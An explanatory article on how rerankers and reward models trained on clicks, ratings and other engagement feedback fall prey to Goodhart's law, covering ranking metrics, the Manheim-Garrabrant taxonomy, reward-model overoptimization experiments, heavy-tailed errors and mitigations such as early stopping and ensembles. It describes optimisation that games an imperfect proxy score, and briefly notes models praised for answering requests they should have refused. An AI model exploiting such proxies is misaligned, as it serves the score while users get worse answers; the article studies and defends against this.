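# Goodhart's law in rerankers tuned to user engagement feedback

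## How rerankers learn from user feedback, and Goodhart's law

A reranker orders a shortlist of candidates in a search, recommendation or question-answering system. In many large systems, a fast retriever first fetches the candidates from a large collection. The reranker then scores and sorts them, and a person or a language model gets the top few. Engineers often train rerankers on engagement feedback, meaning user actions that the system records as signs of quality, such as clicks, likes, thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, copying, and continuing a conversation. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its purpose once somebody optimises it, so a reranker can keep increasing clicks while users get worse results.

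The target is the actual goal, such as a correct answer or a satisfied user. A proxy is a measurable quantity that engineers use in its place, usually because nobody can check the target across millions of queries.

### One query through the two stages

Suppose a customer types "how long do I have to return a damaged laptop" into the help page of an electronics shop that has two million passages of text on file. The retriever has to search all of them in a fraction of a second, so it uses a fast comparison. It may match words, or it may compare a numerical summary of the query with summaries of the passages that the shop computed in advance. It returns 500 candidates. The reranker has only these to score, so it can do more computation on each one. *The Evolution of Reranking Models in Information Retrieval* (Pandit, Mahendru and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design, the cross-encoder,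 which takes the query and one passage together, relates their words to each other and outputs a relevance score. The shop shows the customer the three passages with the highest scores.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model writes an answer from those top passages. The customer may never look at the passages. Any thumbs-up, thumbs-down or complaint is then about the answer, and the engineers have to work out which passage made it good or bad.

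The second stage, reranking, can make a large difference. *MemRerank* (2026), a study of product search, measures results with MRR@5, on which a query scores 100 if the right product comes first, 50 if it comes second, 33 if it comes third, and so on, with 0 for anything below fifth place. Across two product categories and four retrievers, the average score was 2.94 for the retrievers alone and 6.10 after plain reranking by a language model. Both scores are low, partly because the retrievers had the right product among their first 100 candidates for only 32% of queries, and a reranker cannot promote an item that the retriever missed. With one retriever, though, reranking lowered the score for beauty products from 4.46 to 3.29.

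The more common measure is NDCG, which scores a ranked list and gives more credit for good items near the top. It multiplies the grade of the item at position i by 1/log₂(i + 1), so a grade counts in full at position 1, at 0.63 of its value at position 2 and at 0.5 at position 3. It then divides the sum of the weighted grades by the sum for the best possible order, which gives a number between 0 and 1.

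Take three passages from the laptop query. An annotator gives 3 to passage A, which states the rule for damaged goods, 1 to passage B, the general returns policy, and 0 to passage C, an advertisement. The reranker puts them in the order B, A, C:

- Actual order: 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.63 + 0 × 0.5 = 2.89
- Best order (A, B, C): 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.63 + 0 × 0.5 = 3.63
- NDCG = 2.89 / 3.63 = 0.80

Now suppose the grades come from clicks instead of the annotator. B has the more inviting title, so customers might click on B and ignore the rest, which gives B a grade of 1 and A and C a grade of 0. The same list in the same order now has an NDCG of 1.00, although the best passage is in second place. NDCG can't show this error because it is calculated only from the grades and the order.

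### From a logged action to a score

Each time the shop shows a result, it logs the query, the passage, its position and whether the customer clicked. An engineer labels each row 1 for a click and 0 for none. Pandit and colleagues sort the training methods by how many passages they consider at once. Pointwise methods fit a prediction for one passage at a time. If 1,000 customers saw B for this query and 120 clicked, the best-fitting prediction is 0.12; if 90 of 1,000 clicked on A, it is 0.09. The model uses these predictions as scores, so B goes above A. Pairwise methods train the model to put the clicked passage of a pair above the unclicked one. Listwise methods work on the whole order at once. NDCG is hard to train on directly because it doesn't change until two items swap places, and then it jumps, so LambdaRank weights each pair by how much a swap would change NDCG.

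A reward model is trained to predict a rating or a reaction, and engineers use its prediction as a score. The term comes from work on language models, but the click-trained reranker above is also a reward model. Its score of 0.12 is a prediction of clicking, and the calculation does not include whether the passage is correct.

In chat systems, much of the feedback is ordinary text, such as "no, I meant the other file", so the system has to detect it before learning from it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, had GPT-4o-mini look for feedback in conversations they had already annotated by hand. With their improved prompt, it found 36% of the turns that contained feedback and was right about 61% of the turns it flagged, so labels made this way contain errors before any training starts.

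Teams still use feedback because expert annotation is slow and expensive, and annotators have to guess what a stranger wanted. Clicks arrive by the million from the people the system is meant to serve. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, call clicks an important signal, possibly the most important one, in training search rankers. Chat assistants get less feedback of this kind, since users seldom follow links in an answer and only 1–3% of them leave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers therefore recorded the mouse movements and gaze of 59 paid workers who questioned language models about Wikipedia topics, then predicted which of two answers each worker preferred. Models that used only the text were right about 55% of the time, and adding the movements raised this to 64%. That is a real gain over near-chance accuracy, but the predictor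 is still wrong on more than a third of pairs.

Complaints also carry information about quality. *WildFeedback* (2024) mined chat logs for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction, and often traced dissatisfaction to problems with factual accuracy. Designers hope for this connection, in which the proxy (user feedback) changes because the target (answer quality) has changed.

Training on clicks can even improve outcomes that the click labels don't record. *Equip Pre-ranking with Target Attention by Residual Quantization* (2025) describes a model that engineers at the shopping platform Taobao trained on clicks alone for pre-ranking, a light sorting stage before the final one. In an eight-day A/B test, which randomly assigned about 500,000 daily users to each of two versions of the system, the new model raised clicks per view by only 0.57%, but it raised the purchase rate by 4.59% and the value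 of goods sold by 7.57%. The engineers' explanation is that Taobao's live system already favoured items likely to produce valuable sales, so the new model picked up signs of purchase as it learned to tell those items from ones that users never saw. This is plausible, but the main evidence for it is the gain itself. If it is right, the result depends on a purchase objective elsewhere in the system, and a site whose existing rankings are optimised for clicks should not expect the same gain.

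### What each signal records

Likes and thumbs ratings are explicit feedback because the user gives them to express an opinion. The other signals are implicit, meaning the system infers an opinion from something the user did for other reasons.

| Signal | What it records | One ordinary way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Click | The user opened an item | The title promised more than the page held |
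| Like | The user pressed a button of approval | The user likes the author and never read the post |
| Thumb up or down | The user rated an answer | The answer flattered the user's mistaken view |
| Copy | The user copied text from an answer | The user pasted it elsewhere to check it, and it was wrong |
| Regeneration | The user asked for another answer to the same request | The first answer was right and the user was curious |
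| Continued session | The user sent another message | The previous answer failed and the user is trying again |

Clicks also depend heavily on where an item stands on the page, since people look at the top first.

Regeneration rate, or retry rate, is the share of answers for which the user asks the system to try again. It is an unreliable proxy for answer quality, even though a retry looks like a rejection, because users sometimes retry good answers and accept wrong ones. A user may regenerate a good poem four times for fun. But if the system confidently tells the same user that the return window is 60 days when it is 14, the user has no reason to retry. A reranker that lowers the retry rate may have found better passages or merely more convincing ones, and the rate alone doesn't show which.

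A continued session is just as ambiguous. Liu and colleagues annotated every user turn after the first in 34 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chat logs. From the fifth turn on, 85 of 86 turns contained feedback on the previous answer, and across their data the feedback in later turns was often negative and seldom positive. The sample is small, but the pattern is plausible because in many long chats, users are trying to get the model to correct its answers. Praise was also an imperfect signal. Prompts that led to positive feedback scored slightly higher for toxicity than random ones, and when the researchers read them, they found users thanking the model for answering requests it should have refused.

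Different feedback signals can lead to different conclusions about the same change. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) studied a chatbot site that sometimes replayed a stored answer instead of generating a new one. Replaying lowered an answer's chance of winning the visitor's vote by roughly 24 to 27 percentage points. It had no detectable effect on the probability that the visitor asked a second question, which was 8.8% and changed by 0.8 points, within the margin of error. A team that tracked only second questions would therefore have missed the large effect on votes. The second-question result is weak evidence of no effect, however, because visitors' prompts were short and often assigned, so few continued in any case.

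### Label, launch metric and live signal

Feedback enters a ranking system in three places, and mistakes in it do different damage in each.

When feedback is used as a training label, it shapes the model's scores. If people click on inviting titles, the model learns to score inviting titles higher for every query, including queries with no clicks. The damage is widespread but stable enough for engineers to detect. They can freeze the model, have experts grade a sample of its rankings, and compare the grades with the rankings.

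Feedback used as a launch metric decides which finished system goes live, though the model may have learned from something else. *Balancing Trial and Reorder* (2026) describes a launch test of this kind for a delivery app. The engineers hold back the last day of sessions and check how high each ranker placed the stores customers then bought from. A new ranker can launch only if it beats a simple benchmark on first-time purchases at 95% confidence, while a poor result on repeat purchases only triggers a warning. This deliberate trade-off matters because, at settings that favour first-time purchases, the new ranker can do worse than the existing one on repeat orders and still pass. Launch metrics also put pressure on a proxy. A company that runs fifty experiments a year and ships whichever version wins on clicks is optimising clicks, even if no model was ever trained on them. Some teams prefer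 slower launch metrics, such as retention, the share of users still active after a set number of days.

When feedback is used as a live signal, it changes the ranking while people are using it. Suppose the help page moves passages up every hour according to their recent clicks. B reaches the top, collects more clicks because it is at the top, and stays there. If B was ranked first by mistake, those extra clicks make the mistake look correct. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, simulated a simple case in which recommendations shift the user's own preferences. Even in that case, optimizing the measure too far harmed the goal. They conclude that tests on a fixed dataset are very insufficient for such systems, because the dataset cannot react to the algorithm. The delivery app's held-out day is a test of this kind, since it can show that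 a ranker predicts purchases made under yesterday's ranking.

Using a single signal, such as clicks, to train a reranker, decide whether to launch it and update its rankings is convenient but unwise. If clicks diverge from correctness, none of these steps will reveal the problem, because all three rely on the same measure.

### Goodhart's law

Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, estimated how much money the British public would hold at given levels of income and interest rates. The relationship looked stable, and the Bank used it as one argument for dropping direct controls on bank lending, reasoning that it could use interest rates instead. After the Bank dropped the controls in 1971, banks competed hard for deposits, and by 1973 the broad money supply had grown far faster than the old relationship implied. In a 1975 paper, in what he later called a jocular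 footnote, Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The best-known version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her "target" is the number people pursue as a proxy, not the purpose behind it.

Over-optimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the target stops improving or starts to fall. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways this can happen.

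*Regressional* Goodhart can arise whenever the proxy is an imperfect measure of the goal, modelled as proxy = goal + random error. Choosing the highest proxy value selects partly for a high goal value and partly for a lucky error. For example, a reranker that sorts by click rate will place a passage that six of its first ten viewers happened to click above a better one with 400 clicks from 1,000 viewers. The same effect occurs in chat systems that use best-of-n selection, which draws n candidate replies and shows the one with the highest proxy score. The chosen reply is usually good, but its score usually overstates its quality. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, since a Bayesian correction can pull suspiciously high scores back towards the average. How much harm remains depends on the distribution of the error, especially how often very large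 errors occur.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selection reaches extreme values where the usual relationship between the measure and the goal no longer holds. Among ordinary help pages, longer reading time may go with more useful content, but the page with the longest reading time may be one nobody can understand. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute this either to engineers fitting too simple a rule to the ordinary range or to a real change past some threshold, as when a wind gauge reads too low above the speeds it was built for. *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolating and extrapolating. The change can be abrupt, so data from normal operation gives little warning.

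*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on a measure that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. If users tend to copy good answers and a product team then doubles the size of the copy button, copies go up without the answers improving. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and selecting by its score then yields longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant would probably classify part of this differently, because by their definition choosing the longest of several existing passages is selection, not intervention. It becomes causal in their sense when someone starts padding the passages.

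In *adversarial* Goodhart, other people manipulate the metric to serve their own goals. Search engines of the 1990s ranked pages largely by how well their words matched the query, so webmasters stuffed pages with keywords, some of them in hidden text. Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, treat this as a textbook case and add that any technical stand-in for relevance can be gamed in similar ways. If rankings depend on clicks, for example, a seller can pay people to click on its listings.

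*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, a response to an earlier version of this scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be a very useful category and that the regressional kind does not resemble what the original law was about. The second objection has merit, because in the simplest regressional model a higher proxy value still means a higher goal value on average, and the score is just too optimistic. The four kinds are still worth separating for someone running a reranker because they need different repairs. For example, shrinking extreme scores can correct regressional overestimates but does not address clicks bought by a seller.

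### What more data can and cannot fix

People often call user feedback "noisy" when they mean either of two different faults. The first is random variation, or noise in the strict sense, such as when one customer clicks by accident and another is in a hurry. This averages out over many interactions. The second is a systematic gap between the proxy and the target, which collecting more feedback doesn't remove.

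For the laptop query, over the long run, 12% of customers click on B, the general policy, and 9% click on A, the passage with the right answer. After 100 views of each, A will have the higher click rate about one time in four by chance. After 10,000 views of each, it will almost never have the higher rate. The extra data measures the click rates more precisely, but it also makes a ranking based on them wrong almost every time instead of most of the time. Only a different kind of evidence, such as expert grades or a record of whether customers returned their laptops in time, could show that A belongs on top.

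The same distinction matters in a current dispute over chat feedback. Liu and colleagues found that training on the content of users' complaints helped on a benchmark of short questions but not on longer, more complex ones, and they describe the signal as noisy. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the evaluation is at fault. They compared revisions that a model wrote with and without the user's feedback, using synthetic data in which they knew the correct fix as well as more natural conversations. The revisions with feedback resolved the user's problem significantly more often, but language models acting as judges often failed to detect the improvement and preferred the worse answer.

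A result from Liu and colleagues fits this account rather well. They had a strong model rewrite answers that users had complained about, once using the complaint and once from scratch, and a reward model picked the better rewrite. The reward model preferred the rewrite that used the complaint 19% of the time when it was not given the complaint, and 48% of the time when it was. Giving it the complaint therefore changed the result by 29 points, although it still chose the two rewrites only about equally often. These complaints were written and included the user's reason for being unhappy, which a click or a press of the regenerate button does not.

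## What happens when candidates are picked by an imperfect score

Picking the candidate with the highest proxy score usually gives a better result than picking at random. Picking from more and more candidates can undo this gain, because a larger pool also contains more candidates that the proxy overrates. To measure this effect, researchers need to know the true quality of a very large number of candidates, and human ratings on that scale are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters.

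### A gold model in place of people

The "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network), and the researchers treated its score as the true quality of an answer. A language model wrote pairs of answers to the same prompts, and the researchers marked the one with the higher gold score in each pair as preferred. They made 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for checking, and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The training data included which answer in each pair had won, but not the gold scores.

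The researchers then optimised against each proxy with two methods, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model's own parameters over many small steps so that it writes answers with higher proxy scores. Neither method used the gold score, which the researchers tracked separately. They scaled it so that the original model's answers had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

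One of the prompts was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 draws, a proxy of 12 million parameters picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 draws, it picked an answer about a tornado full of debris. The proxy score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell to −0.34. With 30,000 draws, it picked an answer about a pothole, which had a gold score of 0.55. Gold scores on single prompts are this erratic, and a smooth trend appears only in the average over many prompts.

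### Measuring how hard a system optimises

Comparing these runs requires a measure of how far optimisation has moved a system from its starting point. The researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability of each answer x before optimisation, Q(x), with its probability afterwards, P(x):

KL = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x))

The KL divergence is zero when the system's answer probabilities haven't changed, and it grows as the system gives more weight to answers that used to be rare. If a model used to give two answers equally often and now always gives the first, the KL divergence is ln(1/0.5), or about 0.69 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms.

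For best-of-n there is an exact formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To derive it, let u be the fraction of all possible answers that have a lower proxy score than a given answer. For a single draw, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of n draws, the density of u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also the ratio P/Q. The KL divergence is the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) over the selected answers, which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. This average is −1/n, which gives the formula. For large n, each tenfold increase in the number of draws adds about 2.3 nats to the divergence.

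### The rise and fall of the gold score

Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score under best-of-n followed a simple curve in the square root of the KL divergence, which they call d:

gold score = d(α − βd)

The coefficient α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the losses build up. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2:

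| Number of draws n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Most of the gain in the gold score comes from the first few draws. Going from the peak at 148 draws to 1,000 lowers the score only slightly, but 60,000 draws give a result barely better than 4 draws do. The gold score would return to zero at d = 4, which takes about 24 million draws. The proxy score of the selected answer rises throughout, so a team that watches only the proxy sees steady improvement even after the gold score starts to fall.

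The researchers chose the formula using runs of up to 1,000 draws, and it predicted the results of a run of up to 60,000 well. A slightly different formula, d(α − β ln d), fitted the reinforcement learning results. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence to reach the same proxy score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. In that study, which used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, correcting for answer length didn't prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

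Larger proxy models did better, with β falling smoothly as they grew. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were hardly better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. When the answering model had 6 billion parameters instead of 1.2 billion, its answers started out better and selection improved them less, but the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

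Gao and colleagues attribute the losses in β mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which the selected answers are unlike any in the proxy's training data. They think regressional Goodhart mostly lowers α.

The experiment leaves out errors in the labels, which matter a great deal for engagement feedback. Its labels always agreed with the gold score, so the proxy's faults came from its limited size and data. The researchers acknowledge that real labels can differ from what people want, for instance when raters choose an answer that only appears to meet their needs. Click labels have the same fault, so the curve probably understates the danger for a click-trained reranker.

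### How far a reranker resembles best-of-n

Gao and colleagues mention reranking as another name for best-of-n. If the electronics shop's help page scored 500 passages and showed only the top one, it would also be taking the maximum of a learned score. Each extra passage raises the chance of finding a better answer, but also of finding one that the score overrates.

The numbers don't carry over directly to retrieval, though. Best-of-n draws are independent and come from the same distribution, but retrieved passages arrive roughly in order of relevance, so passage 400 is probably worse than passage 4. Searching deeper therefore adds candidates but lowers their average quality, and results may start to decline earlier than the formula implies. For the same reason, the formula's figure of 5.2 nats for 500 independent draws doesn't apply to scoring 500 retrieved passages.

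Most rerankers also show several results. A person can skip an overrated passage and read the next, but a language model that writes its answer from all of them may repeat its errors. Chat systems that draft several replies and send one are closer to true best-of-n, and their engineers set n directly, as those at the chatbot company Chai did.

### How the type of error changes the outcome

The effect of selection depends on the kind of error in the proxy. In this example, proxy = target + error, where the target is the candidate's quality. The table shows the expected quality of the top-scoring candidate under four invented proxies, in standard deviations above the average candidate. It assumes that quality is normally distributed and that candidates are independent.

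| Score used for picking | 4 candidates | 100 candidates | 1,000 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect score | 1.03 | 2.51 | 3.24 |
| Independent normal errors, as large as the differences in quality | 0.73 | 1.77 | 2.29 |
| No error for most candidates, a huge random error for 1 in 200 | 1.01 | 1.52 | 0.02 |
| Correlation of −0.3 with quality | −0.31 | −0.75 | −0.97 |

Independent normal errors shrink the gain and leave it growing. In this case the expected target is the proxy score times a fixed fraction:

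expected target = proxy × Var(target) / (Var(target) + Var(error))

When quality and error have equal variances, half of any advantage in the proxy score is real, on average. The winner among 100 candidates has an average proxy score of 3.55 and an average quality of 1.77. This is the regressional case. Gao and colleagues point out that it can't explain their results by itself, because the gold score would then always rise with the proxy score.

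For the same case, El-Mhamdi and Hoang examine how well the proxy separates the top-scoring candidates from one another. If errors are normally distributed, the correlation between proxy and target among these candidates approaches zero very slowly as the system keeps fewer of them. When the errors are a quarter as large as the differences in quality, the proxy remains useful until the system keeps only about 1 candidate in 3,000. Beyond that, it barely distinguishes good candidates from very good ones, but it doesn't favour bad ones.

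Heavy-tailed errors can erase the gain. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, so enormous values are rare but not negligible. In the table's third row, a fault in the reranker adds a huge random amount to the scores of 1 candidate in 200, regardless of quality. With 4 candidates, there is a 98% chance that none is affected, and selection works almost perfectly. With 1,000, at least one almost certainly is, so the candidate with the largest added amount wins, and its quality is average.

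Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If the errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected quality of candidates scoring above a threshold falls back to the average for all candidates as the threshold rises. A very high score then nearly always comes from one giant error, because that is more likely than a moderately large error combined with very high quality. If the errors are independent but have light enough tails, expected quality instead rises without limit, provided that quality itself has no upper limit.

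Quality often has a limit, since a passage can't be more than completely correct. El-Mhamdi and Hoang studied a target spread evenly between 0 and 1 with errors that follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed distribution. As selection tightened, the expected target rose, then dropped sharply back to its starting value. During the drop, the proxy and the target were negatively correlated among the top scorers. Under a power law, the larger an error must be to clear a threshold, the more it tends to exceed that threshold. Low-quality candidates need the largest errors to be selected, so they end up with the highest scores.

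This case gives a rough rule for how selective a reranker can safely be, though the rule depends heavily on the tails assumed for the target and the errors. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target across all candidates, keeping fewer than the top 49% could be harmful. At 0.99 the limit is 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. By the same rule, a help page that shows 3 passages out of 500 would need about 0.99998, which no engagement signal will reach. When both the target and the errors followed power laws, one of the paper's examples showed harm only when selecting about 1 candidate in 4 million. When the target had the heavier tail, the proxy predicted the target very well among the highest-scoring candidates.

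Reward models don't obviously have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues used the reward model Starling 7B-alpha to score 16,000 short texts written by one language model, and the scores were roughly normal. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores and found only modest ones. This evidence is indirect, because they measured total scores rather than errors, and incomplete, because a search can cover only a tiny part of all possible text. But if the errors are light-tailed, something else must explain the falling gold scores in the OpenAI experiment. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depended on quality, but they say OpenAI's reward models may also have had heavier tails than the open ones they tested.

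Their own counterexample shows that even a slight dependence of the error on quality can eliminate the gain from selection. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Candidates within one standard deviation of the average get a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and all others get an exact score. The errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. Even so, the highest proxy scores come almost entirely from mediocre candidates, because only their scores can be inflated by error, and in the limit the gain disappears. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a worse case in which the errors have the same average and variance at every level of quality but heavier tails for worse candidates. Selecting hard enough on that proxy makes the expected outcome arbitrarily bad.

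If a proxy is negatively related to quality among the candidates, selecting by it does harm from the start. For example, if the two are jointly normal with a correlation of −0.3, the winner's expected quality is −0.3 times its standardised proxy score, so using the proxy to choose between even two candidates is worse than choosing at random. In the model, this happens only when the error depends strongly on quality, falling by more than one point, on average, for each point that quality rises.

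This can happen even if the proxy looks good across the whole collection. Most of the shop's two million passages are irrelevant to returning a damaged laptop, and nobody asking about that would click on them. Clicks and usefulness are therefore correlated across the full collection. But the retriever has already removed nearly all the irrelevant passages. Among the 500 that remain, clicks may depend mostly on the title, and if the vague general pages have the most inviting titles, the correlation turns negative. The Japanese marketplace Mercari may have had this problem when it ranked a feed by taps. It is therefore better to measure the correlation on the candidates that the reranker receives.

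### Rerankers that score more documents

The closest test of these ideas on rerankers did not use engagement feedback. Engineers usually limit how many documents a reranker scores because each one takes time, and they tend to assume that scoring more would improve the results. Jacob, Lindgren and colleagues (2024), in *Drowning in Documents*, tested this assumption by giving existing rerankers progressively more documents, up to the entire collection. They paired the rerankers with strong modern retrievers and included private datasets that the rerankers could not have seen during training. The best rerankers improved the results at first, but the benefit gradually declined as the number of documents grew, and past some point reranking could make the results worse.

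This has the same shape as the gold-score curve and plausibly a similar explanation. A reranker usually trains on documents that a retriever scored as relevant. Deeper in the collection are documents unlike those, and the reranker only has to overrate a few of them to fill the top places. But these rerankers were trained on relevance judgements, so the study doesn't test whether clicks are a good proxy. It shows that selecting hard on an imperfect score can make results worse even when the score is meant to measure the right thing.

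Later studies of reranking depth give mixed results. *Training Documents Reranker with Search Rubrics for Deep Research Agent* (2026) tried 10 to 50 documents per query on two question-answering benchmarks. Performance stopped improving, and sometimes fell, beyond about 30 documents on one and 40 on the other. The paper's explanation is that the reranker reads all the documents together, and a very long input may degrade its performance. This has little to do with Goodhart's law. *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking for Tip-of-the-Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (2026) studied searches for something the user only half remembers and found that candidates ranked 100 to 300 added more noise than relevant material.

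By contrast, *KhyontekAI at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) describes a system that matches social media claims to scientific papers, whose reranker did best with 50 candidates but varied little between 20 and 100. Reranking more candidates can therefore reduce quality but does not always do so, and a test that stops at 100 documents can easily miss a decline that starts later. Engineers have to measure the useful depth for their own retriever and reranker.

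### Stopping early

The simplest remedy is to choose from fewer candidates, by drawing fewer answers or reranking fewer documents. This needs no new model, but engineers have to find the number of candidates, n, at which quality peaks. They can't find it from the proxy score, so they need to measure quality independently, such as with expert grades, at several values of n.

If the best-of-n formula holds, two measurements are enough in principle to estimate the peak without going past it, because the gold score divided by d is a straight line, α − βd. In the invented example, the scores of 0.64 at n = 4 and 0.90 at n = 16 put the peak at about 160 draws, close to the true value of 148. If experts slightly overrated the second set and scored it 0.93, the estimate would jump to about 610 draws. However, the curve is so flat near the top that stopping at 610 would still yield 0.97 of the possible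 1.00. Rough measurements are therefore good enough here, provided that the formula fits the system. It may not fit a reranker with sorted candidates, where it would be safer to measure quality on both sides of the peak.

Stopping early doesn't help if the proxy is negatively related to the target, because it is then best not to optimize for the proxy at all.

### KL penalties

In reinforcement learning, engineers often subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the proxy score during training to limit how far the language model moves from its original behaviour. Gao and colleagues found that this penalty had no measurable benefit beyond early stopping. At a given KL divergence, models trained with the penalty reached higher proxy scores but no higher gold scores. The researchers warn that this result could be sensitive to their training settings.

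Heavy-tailed errors cause a more basic failure, because a model can then raise its average proxy score enormously with almost no KL divergence. Suppose that one answer in a million has a faulty score of 10,000, and training makes such answers a thousand times more common. The average proxy score rises by about 10, but the average quality hardly changes because only one answer in a thousand is faulty. The KL divergence is 0.006 nats, compared with 0.19 for taking the better of two answers. Kwa and colleagues proved that with heavy-tailed scores the proxy average can rise without limit while the KL divergence shrinks towards zero. With light tails, a small KL divergence allows only a small gain. In their search for high-scoring text, a model that produced the best string they found 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of about 13 nats and gained less than 0.03 in average score.

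One proposed way to prevent the worst outcomes in reinforcement learning is to cap the reward or use one with light tails. This doesn't transfer well to rerankers, because squeezing scores into a range from 0 to 1 leaves their order unchanged, so the same overrated passage still comes first. A KL penalty doesn't transfer directly either, since a reranker that always produces the same order has no spread of probabilities to preserve. The nearest equivalent to the penalty is to mix the reranker's score with the retriever's, which stops a passage from rising to the top on the reranker's score alone.

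### Ensembles of reward models

Another approach is to train several reward models and distrust any score on which they differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and a gold model of 7 billion parameters. They trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. In some runs they also flipped a random 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They compared using the average of the five scores, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for differences among the scores.

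Suppose the five models give passage A scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9 and 3.0, and all give passage B a score of 1.1. Averaging puts A first, with 1.28 against 1.1, because of a single extreme score. Ranking by the lowest score puts B first, with 1.1 against 0.8. Subtracting half the variance from the average, the setting that worked best for Coste and colleagues, also puts B first, with 1.1 against 0.91.

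In best-of-n tests with up to 12,500 draws, ensembles of reward models improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single proxy. Taking the ensemble's lowest score or penalising disagreement among its members stopped the gold score from declining as the number of draws grew within that range. Plain averaging still over-optimised when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty methods reduced over-optimisation, and a small KL penalty then prevented it entirely. A single reward model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which reduced performance considerably.

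These results are strong for the errors in the experiment, which came from random label noise and chance differences between models. Taking the lowest score protects against an overrated answer only if at least one model doesn't overrate it. Five rerankers trained on the same clicks will probably all prefer the inviting title. Varying the training data, such as by training one model on expert grades, would be a better safeguard than training all five on clicks. Five models also take about five times the computation on each query, which matters for a reranker that has a fraction of a second to respond.

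### Fresh and larger sets of feedback

Engineers can also retrain the proxy during optimisation, using new labels on the answers that optimisation now produces. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit from their reinforcement-learning formula. If training covers the same total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage, the final gold score rises by β·d·ln k. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same at every stage, which they did not test. By the same calculation, retraining recovers only losses that come from β. It doesn't correct the regressional error in α, and if the new labels are clicks, it can't correct for the difference between clicks and correctness.

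Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how much selection a given amount of feedback can support. Their answer is that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence the system may use. Whichever of the two is smaller sets the limit. If K is small, the system leaves useful information in the feedback unexploited. Once K exceeds ln M, further optimisation has nothing left to draw on and risks chasing errors.

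The reasoning behind the data limit is fairly simple. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M different answers, and it says nothing about any others. The best a system can do is pick the best answer it has information about, and the maximum of N normal draws grows only as √(2 ln N). Their full bound adds a factor p, the fraction of answers that are relevant to a given prompt:

gain ≤ σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

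where σ is the standard deviation of true quality. With 100,000 comparisons, of which 1% bear on a typical query, no method can gain more than 3.9 standard deviations. Ten times as much data raises this ceiling only to 4.5.

They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, using up to 300,000 comparisons on 1,000 prompts. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance, and it held both for best-of-n and for a method that shifts probability towards high-scoring answers. Adding random noise to the labels didn't change the pattern. As in the earlier gold-model experiments, though, the labels came from the gold model, so the result covers scarce feedback and random labelling mistakes, but not feedback that systematically favours the wrong answers.

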